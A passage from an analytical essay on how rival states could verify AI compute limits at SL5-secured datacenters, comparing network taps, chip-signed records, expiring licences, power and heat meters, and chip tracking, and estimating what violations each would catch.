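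This seems more promising than building one trusted computer, but it fails if all three clusters share a flaw. Cankaya therefore calls for the clusters to use different suppliers, hardware and software. That could be difficult for the fast chips, since few companies make them.

### Where the design fits SL5

Both drafts keep sensitive data inside the building and rely on physical guarding. SL5's shielding and power filters would also make it harder to get data past the taps by radio or through the electrical wiring. Cankaya considers it realistic to limit such hidden communication to less than a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate it.

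A Weight Enclave would be a convenient place for a tap because it has a controlled boundary and a cap on outgoing data. With a cap of one megabit per second, at most 10.8 gigabytes could leave in a day, so 90 days of outgoing traffic would fit on a one-terabyte drive. Incoming traffic has no such cap and might need much more storage.

### Where the design conflicts with SL5

#### Sending hashes out

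Thiergart and colleagues prohibit external connections, so an SL5 operator couldn't install the fibre that carries hashes to the verifier. RAND's alternative design, which uses data diodes, might allow this fibre.

At a strictly air-gapped site, the tap could combine the hashes in pairs and keep pairing the results until a single 32-byte hash covered an hour of traffic. Changing any record would change this final hash. The hash and a signature would fit on a few lines of paper. If the verifier already had portal monitors at the doors, those monitors could collect a printed sheet every hour.

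The operator could recalculate the final hash, so nobody could secretly replace it with a stolen encryption key. The signature could also hide data, unless the scheme allowed only one valid signature for each message. Compared with a live link, the hourly sheet would give an operator who had broken into the tap up to an hour to invent a plausible record.

#### Bringing challenges in

The verifier's list of hashes to examine could contain a hidden message. The two sides could prevent this by selecting the sample with a jointly chosen random number, as they could for a nonce. The verifier then couldn't pick records that looked suspicious, unless the agreement allowed a few extra requests.

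New software would be harder to bring in. Cankaya wants the verifier to be able to run new programs on old records. But rerunning a protected model requires its weights, so under SL5 rules the evaluation room would have to be a Weight Enclave, which runs only tested and signed code. The operator would presumably insist on reading the verifier's program first. Reading it wouldn't let the operator change records it had already committed to, but the operator could design future jobs to pass the same test.

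#### Putting the verifier's equipment in a Red Zone

The verifier's cluster would work directly with protected weights, and Cankaya acknowledges that leaking even a few bits from the evaluation room could matter. Few SL5 operators would willingly accept a rival's computers in that room.

The verifier would also install sensors to detect suspicious radio signals and sounds, and might use cameras to prevent tampering. This would conflict with the Red Zone device ban. Guards could replace the cameras, but the sound sensors would probably need an exception, and the radio sensors might too.

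#### Reading encrypted traffic

SL5 requires accelerators in Weight Enclaves to encrypt the data they send each other and to encrypt protected data before the host computer can read it. A tap on those links would record only encrypted data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or someone shares the key, which could weaken security.

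Hashing encrypted traffic would still commit the operator to a record, and the encryption keys could stay inside the evaluation room. But Thiergart and colleagues want the chips to store these keys where the host computer can't reach them, so the chip maker would have to provide a safe way to release the keys for an examination.

#### Proofs instead of an evaluation room

A second plan from Cankaya uses zero-knowledge proofs, which would avoid some of these conflicts. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing its secret inputs. The operator could make the proofs on its own hardware and send them out on a disc, so the verifier wouldn't need a cluster in the Red Zone.

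The method is still slow. In one demonstration, proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 GPU. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take about 28 days on one GPU, or one day on 28 GPUs. Proofs for frontier models would take longer because the models are much larger. Also, no one has yet worked out how to make these proofs reproduce an AI chip's rounding exactly.

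### The design assumes that someone has found the chips

A commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that the two states would still need a chip-tracking system that both trusted. Without one, a government could work with its own companies to build datacenters that the verifier didn't know about. Cankaya agreed that this was an important upstream problem, but said it was outside the draft's scope and its solutions were more political than technical.

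An engineering draft can reasonably leave out location checks, but all of its statistics depend on them. A clean sample of 3,000 records is evidence only about the traffic that passed through the taps, not about chips in another city or 200 GPUs that the operator has moved to an untapped room down the corridor. Inspectors would have to confirm that every declared chip was behind a tap and use seals or portal monitors to keep it there.

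Taps can also miss work that stays within a group. An operator could train a banned model inside a Weight Enclave and never move its weights out. The taps would record the code and data going in and any answers coming out, but not the training.

Cankaya also suggests memory challenges. The verifier fills a server's memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model during the test, and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of the data. Reading local memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds. A probe close to the server might therefore detect data stored elsewhere, although Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this between servers over a network.

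### Records signed by the chips

A chip could record its own work and sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a result. This is the on-chip layer in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. If that software always created a certificate, the operator couldn't run a job without leaving a record.

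An SL5 site would already have much of what this requires. Weight Enclaves (Thiergart et al.) recommends signed code, continuous attestation checks and tamper-evident logs. Inspectors could examine the certificates during each visit and take only a verdict off site. They would need the list of declared chips to notice any that had produced no certificates.

This method could give the most precise view of the chips' work, but both states would have to trust the company that designed the chips and the factory that made them. That trust would be hard to justify. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. If a flaw were in the hardware, the only fix might be to replace the chips. Replacing 4 million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

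### Licences that expire

A chip could also be designed to slow down unless it regularly received a new licence signed by the verifier. At an air-gapped site, a courier could bring the licences in on a disc. Licences for 20,000 chips might take up 2 megabytes, and the operator would have to screen them like any other data from outside.

With 30-day licences and weekly deliveries, the site could miss three deliveries in a row without stopping work. The chip should count its hours of use instead of relying on the date, because the operator controls the clocks inside the air gap.

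Licences could make stolen chips less valuable. If inspectors found a chip missing, the verifier could stop renewing its licence. Unlike a tap, a licence could restrict a chip that the verifier couldn't find. But this works only if the chip has a lock that its owner can't remove. Someone must still track down older chips without such a lock and watch the factories that make new ones.

The operator would have to trust the chip maker and trust its rival not to shut down the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a milder version in which a few of the operator's own chips approve the licences while the verifier monitors their communications. The verifier would then know about every licence but couldn't refuse one. At an SL5 site, it would have to monitor those chips from inside the air gap.

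### Power, heat and limited bandwidth

Power sensors can show that chips are busy when the operator says they are idle. They can also show that the chips use more power than their declared jobs need, or finish those jobs suspiciously slowly. The verifier might need one sensor per chip for precise results. One per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

Scher and Thiergart think a verifier would probably have difficulty telling training from other work by power use alone if a state was trying to disguise the training. The verifier would still have to rerun some of the declared jobs to confirm that the operator had described them accurately.

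SL5 facilities also have power filters to stop outsiders from learning about the chips' activity through the power line. Detailed sensors would have to go inside the Red Zone, where their readings might reveal secrets. A meter outside would show only the site's total power consumption.

Suppose each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so that 20,000 chips use 28 megawatts. Another 500 chips would add 0.7 megawatts, or 2.5%. Normal changes in workload could easily hide that increase. If 2,000 supposedly idle chips were working, the extra 10% would be much easier to notice.

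Heat provides a useful second measurement, because nearly all the electricity that a datacenter uses turns into heat. For a water-cooled site, the heat removed each second is

*Q* = *m* × *c* × Δ*T*,

where *m* is the mass of water flowing each second, *c* is water's specific heat capacity and Δ*T* is the rise in its temperature. Removing 28 megawatts with water that warms by 10°C takes about 670 kilograms of water a second. A sensor on a pipe outside the Red Zone could measure this. If the operator ran extra chips on a hidden power supply, the electricity meter would miss them but the cooling water would still get warmer.

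Another possibility is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips that have fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry a model's answers but not the updates that chips exchange when they train a model together.

For example, one set of training updates for a model with a trillion parameters might take up two terabytes, which would take about 185 days to send at one megabit per second. The same link could carry about 31,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at 32 bits each. Compressing the updates would shorten the sending time, so inspectors would have to review the bandwidth limit as compression methods improved.

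SL5's cap on data leaving a Weight Enclave already makes it difficult for two enclaves to train a model together. The cap doesn't prevent a large training run inside one enclave, so the verifier would need separate limits there, which would make the enclave much less useful for permitted training.

| Method | Place in the six-layer scheme | What crosses the air gap | How often | Whom both sides must trust |
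|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps and evaluation room | Network taps | Hashes and verdicts out; sample choices and new software in | Hourly hashes; weekly samples | Guards and inspected optical parts; each side also trusts its own computers |
| Records signed by chips | On-chip features | Verdicts out; reference values and revocation data in | At each inspection | Chip designer and factory |
| Renewable licences | On-chip features | Licences in | Weekly delivery of 30-day licences | Chip designer, factory and licence issuer |
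| Power and heat sensors | Analog sensors | Totals or a pass/fail result out | Daily | Sensor makers, and whoever guards the sensors |

The intervals in the table are suggestions for an SL5 site. In Cankaya's original design, hashes leave continuously.

### A combination for one site

Suppose two rival states agree to use only approved models and to cap the computing used to train any model. One declares an SL5 site with 20,000 chips in a single building.

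Before the agreement takes effect, inspectors search the building, test a random sample of servers and confirm that every declared chip is behind a tap. After that, portal monitors search people and equipment at the doors and collect a printed hash every hour. Meters outside the Red Zone record power and heat. In the evaluation room, 250 records are examined each week, or 3,000 in 12 weeks. Inspectors return every quarter.

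The combination leaves out licences and chip-signed records because current chips are probably not secure enough for rivals to rely on. It still uses each chip's signature to identify the chip, with inspectors watching.

| Part | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|
| Random tests of servers | Missing chips and replicas |
| Search of the building | Hidden rooms, undeclared chips and cables that bypass the taps |
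| Portal monitors and seals | Chips that leave or arrive between visits |
| Taps and hourly hashes | Records that the operator changes or deletes later |
| Evaluation room | Jobs that the operator described falsely, unapproved models and banned uses |
| Power and heat meters | Large amounts of work on chips that are supposed to be idle |

Suppose the operator wants to use 2,000 of its chips to train a banned model for 90 days. If it moves them to another building, the portal monitors or the next seal check should reveal this. If it leaves them in place and declares them idle, the meters will show power use about 2.8 megawatts higher than declared.

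The operator could instead claim that the chips are running an approved model, but it would then need records of answers that the model produced. If it invents answers and 10% of all records are false, rerunning 29 randomly chosen records has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If the chips produce a few genuine answers and spend the rest of the time training, the declared jobs will seem too slow for the power they use.

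A smaller violation could go undetected. If the verifier can account for chip-hours only to within 2%, the operator could hide 864,000 chip-hours over 90 days, equivalent to 400 chips working full time. The agreement would have to set its limit high enough that this much computing couldn't produce a banned model.

### An undeclared facility

None of these checks would catch the state if it trained the banned model at an undeclared facility. Interviewing the declared site's staff might not help either, because they might know nothing about that facility.

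Verifiers could search for such a facility with satellite images, intelligence, whistleblowers and records from companies that supply datacenter equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a state could build underground or underwater, or disguise the facility. These precautions would probably involve more people and contractors, any of whom might reveal the secret. A state could also spread the training across many small sites, which would be harder to spot from above.

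Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips would be more reliable than looking for secret datacenters, because relatively few companies make advanced AI chips and verifiers can monitor their supply chain. Ideally, verifiers would track each chip from the factory until it is destroyed. This would be easiest for new chips. For chips already sold, verifiers would have to work out where each one went, and some owners might be unable or unwilling to help.

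Even a small gap in tracking could matter. If a state had acquired a million chips and the verifier could trace 98% of them, the 20,000 untraced chips could fill a second site as large as the declared one.
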